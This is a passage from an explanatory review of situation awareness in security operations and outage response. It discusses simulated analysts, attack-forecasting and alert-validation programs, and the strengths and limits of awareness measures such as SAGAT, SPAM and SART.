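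The distributed account leads to the strongest repair, an automatic check that works at any hour, whoever is on call. However, a good software engineer would probably suggest that check without any theory of awareness, and it helps only with faults that someone has anticipated. The account can also become circular, because after almost any failure an investigator can find a fact that existed in one place and was needed in another. For the account to predict anything, its supporters would have to say in advance which information needs to go where.

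Repairing shared situation awareness this way carries the same risk as a common picture during Log4Shell. A prominent "probably an attack" message might have persuaded the engineers who doubted it. Asking each responder to write down an explanation before reading anyone else's would reduce that risk and reveal information that only one person had.

An ordinary post-mortem could provide the evidence to check the interaction account's claim, but Cloudflare's doesn't record who knew about the permissions change, when they joined the response or what they told the others. Calling them earlier might have saved an hour if nobody called them until one o'clock, but it would have achieved little if they joined at noon and the team ignored them.

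## How well can the next step of an attack or an outage be projected?

The three people at the online shop had all the facts they needed to predict that the payment link would overload soon after four o'clock, but none of them predicted it. Projection, the third of Endsley's levels, is difficult to study in real incidents because researchers need to know what people expected before the event, and people rarely write that down.

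Security researchers also use "projection" to mean a program's forecast of an attacker's next move. Such a forecast is distinct from an analyst's own awareness.

### A simulated analyst

Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez (2011), in *Cyber Situation Awareness*, built a computer model of how an analyst decides whether she is seeing an attack. It uses instance-based learning theory, the theory that people make decisions by recalling similar situations and how those turned out. The model covers perception and comprehension but not projection. It is still relevant to projection because an analyst has to recognize an attack from its early steps before she can foresee the later ones.

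The simulated analyst watches 25 events on a company's network, eight of them caused by an attacker. If the analyst does nothing, the attacker controls the web server by the eighth event and the file server by the eleventh. The attacker plants a malicious program among the shared files at the nineteenth event, and an employee runs it at the twenty-first. The detection software raises one false alarm, misses one threat, and delivers its alert about the eighth event only after the thirteenth.

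Each memory holds four facts about a past event: which machine it happened on, which directory it involved, whether there was an alert and whether the operation succeeded. It also records the analyst's decision and whether the event was a threat. When a new event arrives, the model calculates an activation for every memory *i* and recalls the one with the highest:

*Aᵢ* = *Bᵢ* − *Dᵢ* + *εᵢ*

- *Bᵢ* = ln Σ(*t* − *tⱼ*)^(−0.5), where *t* is the number of the current event and the *tⱼ* are the events at which the analyst used this memory before. Frequent and recent use makes it larger.
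- *Dᵢ* is the mismatch. The model codes each of the four facts as a number and adds up the squared differences between the memory and the new event.
- *εᵢ* is random noise, which makes the simulated analyst somewhat unpredictable, as people are.

Suppose the new event is on the file server. One memory, of a threat, matches it exactly, but the analyst last used it 16 events ago. Its activation before noise is ln(0.25), or −1.39. Another memory, of a harmless event, differs only in being on a workstation, a mismatch of 1. She used it one event ago and four events ago, so its activation is ln(1 + 0.5) − 1, or −0.59. The model will usually retrieve the harmless memory and classify the event as harmless, although the threat memory matches better. Cloudflare's responders may have made a similar mistake when their outage reminded them of the recent Aisuru attacks.

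Gonzalez, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2014), in *Cognition and Technology*, give the general formula for how likely each memory is to be recalled:

*pᵢ* = exp(*Aᵢ*/*s*) / Σ exp(*Aⱼ*/*s*)

Here the activations exclude the noise, and *s* sets how large the noise is. With the analyst model's *s* of 0.25, the harmless memory wins about 96 percent of the time. The theory also allows blending, in which a person combines all her memories instead of recalling one. The blended answer is the value *V* that minimizes Σ*pᵢ*(1 − Sim(*V*, *Vᵢ*))², where *Vᵢ* is the value stored in memory *i* and Sim measures how similar two values are. If similarity falls in proportion to the difference between two numbers, the blended answer is the average of the stored values, weighted by *pᵢ*. If a threat is stored as 1 and a harmless event as 0, the blended answer in the example is 0.04. Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez's analyst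 model recalls a single memory for each event instead of blending.

A counter goes up by one each time the simulated analyst judges an event to be a threat. When the counter reaches a set level, which the researchers call her risk tolerance, she declares an attack and shuts down the company's online operations. At each event she also has a 30 percent chance of waiting for the next one, which represents inattention.

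The researchers varied the share of threats in the analyst's memories (25, 50 or 75 percent) and her tolerance, meaning the number of threats she needed before she declared an attack (two, four or six). They ran the scenario 500 times for each setting and measured the share of threats she recognized before stopping, the share of her threat judgments that were correct, and how early she stopped. An analyst with many threats in memory and a low tolerance did better on all three measures than one with few threats in memory and a high tolerance. The mix of memories mattered slightly more than the tolerance. The share of correct threat judgments improved least, because an analyst with many threats in memory is also more likely to mistake harmless events for threats.

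Some of this follows from the simulation's design, because an analyst who needs two threats can stop at the second event, while one who needs six must wait until at least the sixth. Every run also contained an attack, so the simulated analyst never shut down a company that wasn't under attack. In a SOC, where nearly all alerts are harmless, an analyst who declared an attack after two suspicious events would constantly raise false alarms.

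Gonzalez and colleagues add that the simulated analyst was less able to detect a patient attacker, who leaves long gaps between steps. They also describe what the model would need in order to project future events. When the number of open connections on a server passes its limit, for example, the analyst has to judge whether this is a brief rise in demand or an attack, and what will happen to the network if the number keeps growing. The model would therefore have to include the analyst's expectations about the attacker, ordinary users and the effects of her own actions.

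### Does the simulation match real people?

Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez did not test human analysts and said that doing so was their next goal. Their later journal article also relied on simulation, with 500 attack scenarios according to the press summary *Improving cyber attack detection through computer modeling* (2012).

Dutt, Ahn and colleagues then ran a laboratory experiment, reported in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance* (2012). They had 38 paid participants label events as threats or harmless. A new event appeared every four seconds, with 25 in each round. For ten training rounds, one group saw three threats per round and the other saw 13. Both groups then took the same test, which contained eight threats.

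The group that had trained on many threats caught 81 percent of the threats in the test, and the other group caught 37 percent. The simulation had predicted a difference in that direction. It had also predicted that the group trained on many threats would raise fewer false alarms, but the experiment did not confirm this. That group wrongly flagged 8 percent of harmless events, compared with 4 percent for the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

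The participants' notes suggest why the first group did better. An event was a threat if someone outside the company had caused it and the detection software had raised an alert. Nobody told the participants this rule, and after each round they learned only how many answers they had got right and wrong. Those who saw many threats came to rely mostly on the user's location and whether there was an alert. Those who saw few paid more attention to the word "malicious" in the description, which was an unreliable sign.

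The experiment therefore supports one of the simulation's predictions but doesn't test how the simulated memory works. The researchers fitted the results with a different model, which adds up weighted cues and has no memories or activations. People could show the same improvement whether they recalled similar cases or worked out a rule from examples.

In *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, people who knew more about security recognized more malicious events and mislabeled fewer harmless ones. That experiment and the one with 38 participants tested whether people could recognize an attack in events they had seen, not whether they could predict what the attacker would do next. To test prediction, a researcher could stop the scenario at the eighth event, when the attacker has just taken over the web server, and ask participants which machine he will try to reach next.

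### Forecasting from past attacks

Programs forecast attacks in two main ways. They can work out what the network allows an attacker to do, or learn from past attacks what usually comes next.

An attack graph is the standard tool for the first approach. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (2004), each box in the graph is one action by an intruder, and a path from top to bottom is a complete attack. Software builds the graph from scans of the machines, information about how they connect and a list of known vulnerabilities. If a flaw lets outsiders run programs on the web server, and the web server can write to the file server, the graph contains a path from the internet to the company's files. The graph helps defenders decide what to repair, but a large network has many such paths, and the graph alone doesn't show which one an intruder will take.

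For the second approach, researchers often use Markov models, which estimate the next step from the current one. Variable-order Markov models, such as the one in *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also use earlier steps when they help. The same paper describes a program by Kuwano and colleagues that forecasts attacks much as an online shop recommends products, treating groups of attackers as customers and their techniques as purchases.

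Băbălău and Nadeem (2024), in *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs*, combine the two approaches. SOCs often lack the information about machines and vulnerabilities that a traditional attack graph needs, so their program builds its graphs from alerts:

1. It groups the alerts between each pair of network addresses into episodes. An episode has an attack stage, such as looking for vulnerabilities, and a target service, such as the web server.
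2. It learns a network of states from past sequences of episodes. Similar episodes get separate states if they tend to lead to different outcomes. Serious alerts are rare and come near the end of an attack, so the program learns the sequences backward, which makes those alerts stand out.
3. To make a forecast, it reverses the network and finds every path that fits the episodes so far. If 30 of the 42 sequences that reached one state went on to the same next state, that step has a probability of 0.71.
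4. It multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds up the paths that lead to the same next action.

In one worked example, the attacker has looked for services, looked for vulnerabilities and flooded a server with traffic. Two attack paths match these steps, and the program estimates a 75 percent chance that the attacker will next take over computing resources and a 25 percent chance that he will steal data.

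The best version listed the correct next action among its top three guesses 67 percent of the time, compared with an average of 43 percent for three simpler methods. The alerts came from a commercial SOC and a student hacking competition. The forecasts cover the stage and service of the next action, but not its timing. Because the program learns from past attacks, it will probably do worse when an attacker changes methods.

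Six analysts from the commercial SOC used the graphs in two scenarios. In interviews, they indicated that the forecasts helped them prioritize incidents. Their feedback is a good reason to test the tool further, but it doesn't show that they predicted attacks more accurately with it.

*A Survey on Threat Situation Awareness Systems* (Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues, 2021) found that most work on cyber SA still dealt with the lower levels, and that experts handled the higher levels by hand, slowly and with errors. Forecasting programs have improved since then, but a SOC also needs to know whether a forecast would change what its analysts investigate.

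### What if a program could see what happened next?

*Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* tests an automated validator, a program that ranks alerts by how likely they are to be part of an attack. Karunasingha and colleagues gave the validator three levels of information, named after Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

- **Perception** is the alert itself, with its type and the programs, files or connections involved. An existing detector called Captain supplies it.
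- **Comprehension** adds the activity that led up to the alert. A second program, Kairos, traces which process started another, read a file or opened a connection. It then splits the result into smaller graphs, each a possible account of what happened.
- **Projection** adds what the computer did in the 10 to 100 minutes after the alert. The researchers took this from the recording, so nothing in the experiment forecasts anything.

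The paper gives an example of why later activity might help. An alert late in one attack was already recognizable as malicious from earlier activity, because the attacker had run malicious modules and tried to insert code into a privileged program. An earlier alert from the same attack showed only a short-lived process and a failed outbound connection, which could easily have been innocent. Later activity, including a successful connection to the attacker, made it much clearer that this alert was part of an attack. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, three of twelve analysts dismissed a blocked connection that was part of a real attack, so people find such cases difficult too.

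The validator scores each of the smaller graphs by how unusual it is, using features such as its size, the number of files and processes in it, and how anomalous their interactions are. It then combines the scores on the principle that an alert is malicious if at least one of its graphs is:

*P* = 1 − Π(1 − *pⱼ*)^*wⱼ*

Here *pⱼ* is the probability that graph *j* is malicious and *wⱼ* is its weight. If two graphs have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and both have a weight of 1, the alert gets 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 0.6. The details of the alert then adjust this figure slightly. The researchers trained the validator on alerts they knew belonged to attacks and treated the rest as unknown, because some of them could also have been malicious.

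They tested it on Cadets and Theia, two sets of recordings of attackers breaking into monitored computers, both from a US military research program. They trained it on some days of recordings and tested it on another. The table shows where the real attack alerts ranked.

| Recording | Information used | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | In the top 20 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | Up to the alert | 43% | 57% | 71% | 13.57 |
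| Cadets | Plus the next 60 minutes | 43% | 71% | 71% | 12.57 |
| Theia | Up to the alert | 75% | 75% | 75% | 22.0 |
| Theia | Plus the next 40 minutes | 50% | 50% | 100% | 8.5 |

Karunasingha and colleagues conclude that causal context, the comprehension level, substantially improves validation. The validator achieved mean ranks of 13.57 on Cadets and 22.0 on Theia. Ranking alerts only by how anomalous the surrounding activity was gave mean ranks of about 18 on Cadets and 95 or 167 on Theia, depending on the method. But these simpler rankings used the same reconstructed activity, so the comparison shows the benefit of training a program to interpret causal context more than the benefit of having that context. Captain doesn't rank its alerts, so the researchers had no perception-only result to compare with.

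The improvement in mean rank on Theia, from 22.0 to 8.5, depends on very few alerts. All the Theia percentages are multiples of 25, which suggests that the test contained only four attack alerts. If so, three were in the top five before the extra information was added, and the fourth was between 76th and 82nd place. The extra 40 minutes moved the fourth alert into the top 20, which accounts for the lower mean, but at least one of the other three fell from the top five to below tenth place. An analyst with time for only five alerts would have found three real ones without the extra information and two with it. On Cadets, which had seven attack alerts, the average gain was one place.

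More time did not steadily improve the ranking. As the researchers extended the period from 10 to 100 minutes, some alerts rose and then fell. Alerts that already ranked high changed little, while lower ones moved a lot. The researchers chose 40 and 60 minutes based on the known length of the attacks, which a SOC wouldn't have in advance. On Theia, there were so many false alerts that processing them took a lot of resources, so the researchers also left out alerts from outside the attack period, which a SOC couldn't do either.

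A SOC using this method today would have to wait for the extra activity to happen. At the US supercomputing center, the attacker who broke in at 3:42 a.m. was scanning other machines two minutes later, so a 40-minute wait could be harmful. A forecast would avoid the wait, but it would sometimes be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that forecasts would help as much as recorded activity. They suggest adding later activity only for alerts that remain unclear, which makes sense because it made little difference to the clear ones.

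No people took part in the experiment, so it did not measure anyone's awareness. The researchers also say they did not model the limits of human thinking. An analyst who saw the same graphs might understand the attack sooner than the validator, or might be overwhelmed.

### Projecting an outage

An engineer handling an outage doesn't usually face an attacker, but she still has to predict how the system will behave. She mostly needs to know whether some part of it is about to reach a limit, whether the failure will spread, and what her own repair will do.

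It is easy to predict when a resource will run out if its use grows steadily. If a disk is 70 percent full and gains two points an hour, it will be full in 15 hours, and monitoring software can calculate this and page someone in time. Queueing delays are harder to predict because they grow much faster than load. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time to answer a request is the time the work itself takes divided by the share of capacity still free. Requests therefore take, on average, twice as long as the work at 50 percent load, ten times as long at 90 percent and twenty times as long at 95 percent. An engineer who projects a straight line from delays at lower loads will greatly underestimate delays near full capacity.

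Failures spread when the remaining machines take over the work of those that failed. Suppose five datacenters each run at 70 percent of capacity and share the load equally. If one fails, the other four rise to 87.5 percent, which they can handle. If a second fails, the remaining three would need to run at 117 percent, so they will probably fail too. Software that retries failed requests adds load when there is least room for it. An engineer who sees only that three of the five datacenters are still up may not realize that the service is about to go down completely.

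A repair can also cause a new overload. Suppose a login service normally gets 1,000 attempts a minute, can handle 1,250, and is down for an hour. If everyone who couldn't log in is still waiting, the repaired service faces 60,000 extra attempts and can handle only 250 of them a minute, so it needs four hours to catch up. A similar backlog overwhelmed Cloudflare's customer dashboard ten minutes after engineers had installed the good file across the network.

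Most evidence on how well engineers make these predictions comes from individual cases. Etsy's engineers correctly predicted that turning off the sidebar would help the homepage. Engineers who changed the version of Apache expected to affect one server but affected several hundred. Grayson's finding that overload is hard to see as it spreads suggests that engineers often recognize it late.

We can't tell from these cases how often engineers predict correctly. When a repair works as expected, the incident may end before anyone thinks it worth studying, so published cases probably contain a disproportionate share of wrong predictions. But hindsight can make predictions seem more accurate than they were, because an engineer who remembers the outcome may believe she expected it.

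A team could collect better evidence by having responders post a short prediction before each repair, such as "errors should fall below 1 percent within five minutes". Posting one takes a few seconds, and the telemetry will show whether the prediction was right. After fifty repairs, the team would know roughly how often its predictions come true, and might find, for example, that it judges the effect of undoing a release well but regularly underestimates backlogs.

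## How is awareness measured, and how good are the measures?

A log of engineers' predictions shows whether they expected the right thing, but not what they had noticed or how they explained it. To learn that, researchers have to ask people, watch them or infer it from their work. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 tools for measuring awareness. The tools fall into four groups: questions with right and wrong answers, self-ratings, observer ratings and physiological signals. Some researchers use performance, such as response time, as a substitute.

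To measure how well analysts follow an attack, a researcher might write a 30-minute scenario for a simulated SOC in which an intruder guesses an employee's password, reads the employee's mail and then tries to reach the payroll server. Because she wrote the scenario, she knows the ground truth, which is the actual state of the system at every moment.

### Questions during a pause

Endsley's own method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), uses freeze probes. These are questions that people answer during a pause in the simulation, with their screens hidden. The procedure that Moens and colleagues recommend works like this:

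1. The researcher derives the questions from the analysts' goals, usually through a goal-directed task analysis.
2. Each analyst does three to five practice runs to get used to the pauses.
3. The simulation stops at a random moment, though not in the first three minutes, and the screens go blank.
4. The analyst answers 10 to 15 short questions covering perception, comprehension and projection.
5. The simulation resumes within two minutes. It stops at least once or twice more, at intervals of three to six minutes.
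6. The researcher compares the answers with the ground truth and scores each level separately.

The answers show what the analyst knew at that moment, before she could find out how the attack ended. They also show at which level her awareness failed, but not why. If she doesn't know that the intruder has opened the mailbox, she may have overlooked the log entry, misread it or forgotten it.

SAGAT doesn't seem to be mainly a memory test, even though the analyst can't look at her screens during the pauses for questions. Endsley's analysis of earlier studies found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. The pauses also seem to do little harm to the work, since none of 11 studies that checked found that they worsened performance or workload.

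The questions may still change what people are aware of. Someone who reads a question about the payroll server may start thinking about it for the first time. This could be a bigger problem in security than in aviation. A pilot already knows that the other aircraft exist, but an analyst who is asked "Has the intruder reached the payroll server?" learns that there is an intruder. Researchers can reduce the problem by including questions about things that haven't happened and running some scenarios without an attack.

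### Questions while the work continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures awareness without pausing the task. The researcher asks the analyst, by message or through a colleague, whether she is ready for a question. When she accepts, she gets one question and can use her screens to answer it. The researcher records whether the answer is right and how long it took.

According to *CyberCog* (Rajivan, 2011), SPAM assumes that awareness means knowing where to find information, not remembering it. This suits analysts, who constantly look things up. If one analyst takes four seconds to name the compromised account and another takes forty, the first probably knew the answer or where to find it, and the second probably had to search.

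A slow answer can also mean that the analyst was busy, and SPAM scores correlate with workload. If people can postpone a question, they tend to answer in quiet periods, so the researcher learns least about the busy ones. The questions can also disrupt the work. Moens and colleagues report that six of 15 studies found SPAM worsened performance or workload, although one study in construction found it less intrusive than SAGAT.

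### Ratings, signals and results

The most common self-rating is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). In its full version, the analyst rates ten aspects of the scenario from 1 to 7 after it ends. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. Four concern the attention she could supply, including her spare mental capacity. Three concern her understanding, for example how much information she had and how good it was. The researcher adds up each group and calculates

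*SART* = *understanding* − (*demand* − *supply*).

An analyst with 15 points for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply of attention scores 21 (15 − 12 + 18), on a scale from −14 to 46. Seven of the ten ratings concern demand and supply of attention, so an analyst who finds an attack easy to handle can score high even if she has misunderstood it.

SART is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt people's work, but most studies that compared it with probes found no significant correlation between the two. Endsley attributes this to people rating their confidence and workload instead of their awareness. The outcome may also influence their ratings, so an analyst who stopped an attack by luck will probably remember having understood it. The same doubt applies to the high self-ratings that SOC staff reported to Kokulu's team.

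Self-ratings are more informative alongside a test. In a method called QUASA, people judge statements about the situation as true or false and rate their confidence in each answer. In one study, people with higher SART scores were more confident in these answers but less accurate. If an analyst's confidence doesn't match her accuracy, she may stop checking too early or keep checking things she already knows.

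With observer ratings, a trained expert watches people work and scores a list of behaviors, such as whether they ask for missing information or warn colleagues about what could happen next. One such scale, SABARS, has been used with soldiers, police and SOC operators. In a study of 14 infantry participants, those who scored higher on SABARS also tended to score higher on SAGAT. Observer ratings are practical when a task can't be interrupted, and researchers can also make them from a recording. But observers can only judge what they see and hear, so an analyst who reads silently gives them almost nothing to score, however well the analyst understands the attack. In healthcare, ratings of awareness have often been less reliable than ratings of other skills, such as communication.

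Physiological measures, by contrast, keep recording when a person says nothing. An eye tracker can show that the analyst looked at the successful login for two seconds, but not whether she realized what it meant, so it captures perception at best. Moens and colleagues describe a review of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it. Four found a significant correlation for at least one eye-movement measure. Three studies of brain activity all found correlations with probe scores, which is promising but limited evidence. Eye movements and heart rate also change with workload, so a change in either is hard to interpret alone. Eye trackers need calibration for each person and work less reliably in changing light.

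The last approach is to infer awareness from results, such as how quickly the analyst isolates a machine or how many mistakes she makes. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) describes how awareness leads to a decision and then an action, which changes the situation. A researcher who measures only the result can't tell which step went wrong. An analyst may take 20 minutes to isolate a machine because she didn't understand the attack, or because she understood it in two minutes but waited another 18 for permission.

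### A worked example

Suppose 20 analysts face the intruder using the company's old dashboard and another 20 use a new one. The researcher pauses each run three times and asks four questions per level at each pause, so each group gives 240 answers per level.

| Level | Example question | Correct with old dashboard | Correct with new dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many accounts have had failed logins? | 144 (60%) | 204 (85%) |
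| Comprehension | Is someone guessing passwords, or is a program misconfigured? | 132 (55%) | 132 (55%) |
| Projection | Which machine is in danger next? | 120 (50%) | 84 (35%) |
| All levels | | 396 (55%) | 420 (58%) |

The new dashboard has a slightly better total score. The separate scores show that people perceived more with it, understood no more and made worse predictions, perhaps because it displays more numbers and hides how they change. Moens and colleagues advise against combining levels because a total can hide this kind of difference. The 240 answers also came from just 20 people. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so treating all 240 as independent observations would make the results look far more certain than they are.

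True-or-false statements are quicker to answer but need a different score, because guessing gets half of them right and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Signal detection theory separates what people know from how readily they say "true". Suppose one analyst judges 20 true and 20 false statements at each level. Her hit rate is the share of true statements she accepts, and her false-alarm rate is the share of false ones she accepts. Her sensitivity is

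*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. At the comprehension level she accepts 16 of the 20 true statements and four of the 20 false ones, so *d′* = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Someone who was only guessing would score about zero.

| Level | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
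|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Comprehension | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Projection | 60% | 40% | 0.51 |

Suppose a colleague accepts 19 of the true comprehension statements and ten of the false ones. She gets 29 of 40 right, compared with the first analyst's 32, but her *d′* is almost the same, at 1.64. She can tell true statements from false ones about equally well but is more willing to believe that something has happened. Advice on how much evidence to require might help her more than a better display.

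With so few statements, *d′* is only a rough estimate. One more false alarm would lower the first analyst's comprehension score from 1.68 to 1.52. A perfect hit rate would make *d′* infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly in that case.

### How strong is the evidence?

Moens and colleagues conclude that SAGAT is the current gold standard. In 152 studies where researchers expected a difference in awareness, for example between two displays or between experts and novices, SAGAT detected it 85.5 percent of the time. Its detection rate was 94 percent in the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly. SPAM's rate was 64 percent. This rate is also called sensitivity, but it is unrelated to *d′*. It is an imperfect test of a method, because when the method finds no difference, the researchers' expectation may have been wrong.

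The only evidence for SAGAT's validity that Moens and colleagues cite comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it. They point out that her reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. The data are therefore unlikely to be biased toward her method, but she still decided which results to count.

In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) examined those decisions in the part of Endsley's analysis that tested whether people with better awareness also perform better. Endsley gave a paper full marks for predicting performance if it reported at least one statistically significant positive correlation, however many others it reported. When she averaged the correlations, she left out those that were neither significant nor close to it.

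A paper can easily earn full marks this way. The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has a 41 percent chance of finding any one correlation significant, and the chance of finding at least one of three significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 percent. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because the calculation assumes the three results are independent, and results from the same participants usually overlap. Even so, papers that test more correlations are more likely to score well.

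Bakdash and colleagues recalculated the average from 38 of Endsley's 46 papers, including all 241 reported correlations. It fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 92 percent of the individual correlations were below 0.46. Even 0.29 may be too high, because fourteen papers mentioned another 139 results without giving figures, often saying only that they were not significant. Ten papers had also treated repeated measurements as if they came from different people. One of them reported a correlation from ten participants as though there had been more than fifty.

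Endsley selected results on the grounds that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. This is sensible, since knowing which accounts an intruder has tried may not affect how quickly an analyst writes her report. But researchers should decide which connections are relevant before they see the results. If they count only the connections that turn out to be significant, they are almost certain to confirm the theory.

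Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) followed the critique with a full meta-analysis of 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, with a plausible range for individual correlations from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association with performance.

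If a researcher divides people into a better and a worse half on awareness, and again on performance, a correlation of 0.26 means that someone in the better half on awareness has about a 58 percent chance of being in the better half on performance. The chance would be 65 percent with a correlation of 0.46, and 50 percent with no correlation.

So awareness scores are poor predictors of performance. The scores may contain a lot of error, the performance measures may be crude, or awareness may matter less than Endsley's theory suggests. A correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations, so it doesn't prove that SAGAT fails to measure awareness. But a company shouldn't assume that a dashboard that raises awareness scores will also improve results.

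There is also little evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results. One review looked for such evidence in five studies, found it in two, and rated its quality as low. Among nursing students, a common measure of how well the questions agree with one another ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A low value isn't necessarily a fault, because an analyst may know a lot about the mail server and nothing about payroll. But it is another reason to be cautious about judging one person from a few questions.

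SAGAT may also look better than other measures partly because researchers use it as the standard. When observer ratings disagree with it, people tend to assume the ratings are wrong, but the observers may be measuring something different and useful, such as how well a team communicates.

### What researchers have measured in security work

Only one of the 14 reviews that Moens and colleagues found was about cybersecurity. In *Understanding Situation Awareness in SOCs, A Systematic Literature Review*, Ofte and Katsikas found a few precise, specialized measurements in research on tools, but concluded that the field relies too much on indirect measures. Some tool developers also worked without a theory of awareness, so it is hard to say what they measured.

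The awareness of whole systems is measured even less well. Moens and colleagues found reports that cybersecurity researchers had measured it with self-ratings and eye tracking, but few of the original studies they checked described a measurement tool. Those that discussed measurement mostly modeled awareness instead of measuring it. One of their examples is Dutt and Gonzalez's simulated analyst, which involved no human participants.

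CyberCog, which Rajivan built for his master's thesis, was an early attempt to test people under controlled conditions. It simulates a three-person team of analysts. Rajivan based the alerts on logs from a 2010 defense exercise at West Point and rewrote them in plain English so that people without security training could do the work. Each participant learns to recognize different attacks and has information the others lack. For example, only one can look up vulnerabilities, and only one can read news of attacks elsewhere.

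This division lets a researcher test team awareness, which Cooke understands as arising from interaction. The researcher puts an obstacle into the scenario that no member can overcome alone, then watches whether and how the team notices it and what the team does next. The software records which alerts people mark as important, how they classify them, what they search for and what they share. At the end, each participant writes a separate account of the attack and rates their own confidence.

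Rajivan tried the system on one team of three non-experts.

| What the team had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify attack events | 40% correct |
| Identify false alarms | 95.8% correct |
| Identify reconnaissance, such as scans for open ports | 86.1% correct |
| Identify failed attacks | 0% correct (there was only one) |
| Identify affected machines | 40% correct |
| Trace the attacker's path | Wrong |
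| Plan a response | Wrong |

Each percentage is the share of events of that type that the team labeled correctly, so a team that called everything a false alarm would score 100 percent on the second row. Combining rows is more informative. The team labeled at most 4.2 percent of the false alarms as attacks, which, with a hit rate of 40 percent, gives a *d′* of about 1.5 or higher, not far below the 1.68 in the earlier example. The participants may therefore have been fairly good at telling attacks from false alarms but too reluctant to call anything an attack. They clearly didn't understand the attack as a whole, since they got its path wrong.

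One team is enough to show that non-experts can do the task, which was Rajivan's aim, but not to show that the scores measure awareness. He treats higher team scores as a sign of higher awareness, though he acknowledges that people can perform well with little of it. He also compares the record of marked alerts to SPAM, which seems too generous because SPAM relies on questions and nobody asked the participants any. In the pilot, someone marked an alert about an attempted attack on a web server 16 seconds after it appeared. About six minutes later, someone classified as false another alert of the same kind between the same two machines. The log shows that a participant noticed the activity quickly, but not what anyone thought it meant.

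Defense competitions offer more participants and more pressure. *Situational Awareness as a Measure of Performance in Cyber Security Collaborative Work* describes trial data collection at a college competition in the Pacific Rim region and proposes that awareness predicts how well defenders perform. A follow-up, *Gamification for Measuring Cyber Security Situational Awareness*, describes plans to collect data there every year and to build measurements of awareness into games. Both papers provide better evidence that awareness can be measured in these settings than that it predicts performance.

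A newer approach scores trainees automatically while they work. *Measuring the Unseen*, by Damianou and colleagues (2026), describes such a system for cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people practice defending against attacks. The system divides awareness into perception, comprehension, projection and "resolution". It scores each by combining weighted measures of how fast trainees respond, how many reasoning steps they take and in what order, which tools they use and how effectively, how many hints they request, and how their decisions turn out. In exercises with people of different levels of expertise, the scores correlated strongly with experts' evaluations and separated strong performers from weak ones.

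These results would look much the same if the system measured skill rather than awareness. A trainee who has done a similar exercise before might run the right commands in the right order from habit. He would be fast, take few steps and need no hints, so he would score well on comprehension without having worked out what the intruder wants. Experts who judged him by the same behavior would also rate him highly. Experienced people would do better than beginners on almost any sensible test of security work. The system also counts resolution as part of awareness, although Endsley deliberately keeps the two separate.

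Artioli, Andreolini and colleagues use similar data in *Evaluating Trainees in Large Cyber Exercises*, but describe their method more modestly, as a way to assess trainees' activity. They draw a graph of what each trainee did and compare it with a reference graph. One of their scores is based on the parts that appear in only one of the two graphs. If the reference contains steps A, B, C and D and the trainee took A, B and E, the differences are C, D and E. An instructor can then see which steps the trainee skipped or added and ask why.

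For training, it may not matter much whether a score reflects awareness or skill, since an instructor wants to improve both. It matters a great deal when a company uses the score to claim that a tool improves understanding. Researchers could test what the score reflects by pausing some exercises, asking freeze probes, and checking whether the automatic score predicts the answers among trainees with equal experience. They could also change the scenario so that the usual response is wrong. Trainees who rely on habit should then keep scoring well on speed while their answers get worse.

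### Why analysts are hard to test

In a real SOC, nobody knows the ground truth at the time. An analyst who says that there is no intruder may be right, or an intruder may have deleted the logs. Experts' answers are not a fully reliable standard either, since Moosmann and colleagues gave two different verdicts on one of their own test cases. SREs are easier to assess because engineers usually find the cause of an outage eventually. A researcher can record what responders believe during the incident and score it after the post-mortem. Security researchers can do the same for attacks that are later discovered, but this leaves out the attacks that everybody missed. Planted attacks avoid this problem because the people who planted them know what they did.

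Analysts don't normally work from memory, so hiding the simulator's screens penalizes a good analyst who looks up network addresses in seconds instead of memorizing them. Researchers could use SPAM for these details and keep the freeze probes for what an analyst should know without looking, such as which explanation she currently favors, what evidence would change her mind and which system is most at risk.

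The timing of SAGAT also suits flying better than investigating. Ten to 15 questions in two minutes leave eight to 12 seconds for each, which is enough to name a machine but not to explain why an alert is suspicious. Analysts often go wrong in their explanations, as they did in Moosmann's study. Pausing every three to six minutes would also interrupt an eight-hour shift 80 to 160 times. A study of long investigations would need fewer pauses and longer answers, and evidence from shorter tasks may not apply to that version.

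Researchers can't pause a live incident to question responders, because the attack or outage continues. Moens and colleagues mention that a coworker who knows about the experiment can ask real-time probes as part of the scenario. Incident commanders already ask similar questions in chat, such as "Which systems are affected, and what do we expect next?" The replies are time-stamped, so a researcher can check them later. The researcher would have to agree on the questions in advance and put them to several responders separately.

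### Does better awareness lead to better security?

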